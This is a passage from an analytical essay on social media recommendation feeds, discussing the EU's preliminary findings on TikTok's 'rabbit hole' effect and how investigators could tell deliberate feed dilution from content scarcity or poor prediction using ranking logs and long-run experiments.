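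In November the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's "For You" feed in breach over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) explains that TikTok allegedly failed to adequately assess and mitigate the risk that users will repeatedly see content that harms their mental health. All of these preliminary findings set out the Commission's case and are not final decisions.

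The objections to autoplay and infinite scroll fit the theory of weak self-control better than Hébert and Zhong's theory. The user in their model reconsiders at every moment whether to stay, so it makes no difference to her whether the next video starts by itself. The Commission also uses "rabbit holes" differently from Hébert and Zhong, who mean too much depth on too few topics. A feed could cause the harm that worries the Commission just by repeating whatever a troubled user watches longest, without withholding anything useful. A company can break the law by failing to assess a risk, so even a final decision against TikTok would not establish that it deliberately diluted its feed.

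### Telling dilution from scarcity

A user who scrolls past 84 irrelevant videos to reach a useful one can't tell why it took so long. Perhaps few people have made videos about her question. The platform may also have failed to recognise the videos that would help, used her attention to reward creators, as in the model by Chen, Li and Preuss, or deliberately held back videos it knew she wanted.

Milli and colleagues' audit gives some evidence that scarcity isn't the whole explanation. Participants liked the newest tweets from accounts they followed almost as much as Twitter's top ten, so the best of both lists would have made a better set of ten from existing tweets. But Twitter may not have known which tweets they would like.

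Platforms predict users' survey answers poorly. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If ratings follow a bell curve and the platform shows only the 10% of posts with the highest predicted ratings, the actual ratings of those posts would average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for all posts. With perfect prediction, they would average 1.75 standard deviations above it. Even a platform that aimed only to please its users would therefore miss most of the posts they would have liked best.

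Engineers can also dilute a feed without intending to. If they train the ranking software to favour videos after which people keep watching, a video that answers the film-goer's question gets a low score, because people like her leave once they have seen it. The engineers may believe they are measuring interest, but the software has learned to delay the answer.

Internal records could distinguish between these explanations. The most useful would be logs of every item the ranking software scored for a user, with its predicted relevance and final position. The table shows the pattern to expect under each explanation.

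| Cause | Items the software considered | If creators post more relevant videos | If prediction improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce content | Few are relevant | Useful items arrive sooner | Little change |
| Poor prediction | Relevant items have low predicted relevance | Useful items arrive somewhat sooner | Useful items arrive sooner |
| Dilution | Items with high predicted relevance rank low | Little change | Little change |

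The logs would have to record how informative items are as well as whether they are relevant. A diluted feed shows rarer, more precise answers instead of quick, imperfect ones, so investigators should look for quick answers that the software classified as relevant but ranked low. The ranking formula would also show whether an item loses points when people tend to leave after seeing it.

Total time spent on a feed rises both when users find more to enjoy and when they have to wait longer for it. A platform could distinguish the two by also measuring how long it takes a user to first see something she values, if it asked a random sample of users what they valued.

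A platform could test for dilution directly by showing a random group the most relevant items first for more than a year. If the group's visits became shorter and more frequent, the usual feed had probably been delaying them. Facebook's nine-year experiment with ads suggests that a test of this length is feasible. Investigators would need records of launch decisions to establish that the delay was deliberate, especially records of managers rejecting a change because it reduced time spent, even though they saw that it helped people finish sooner.
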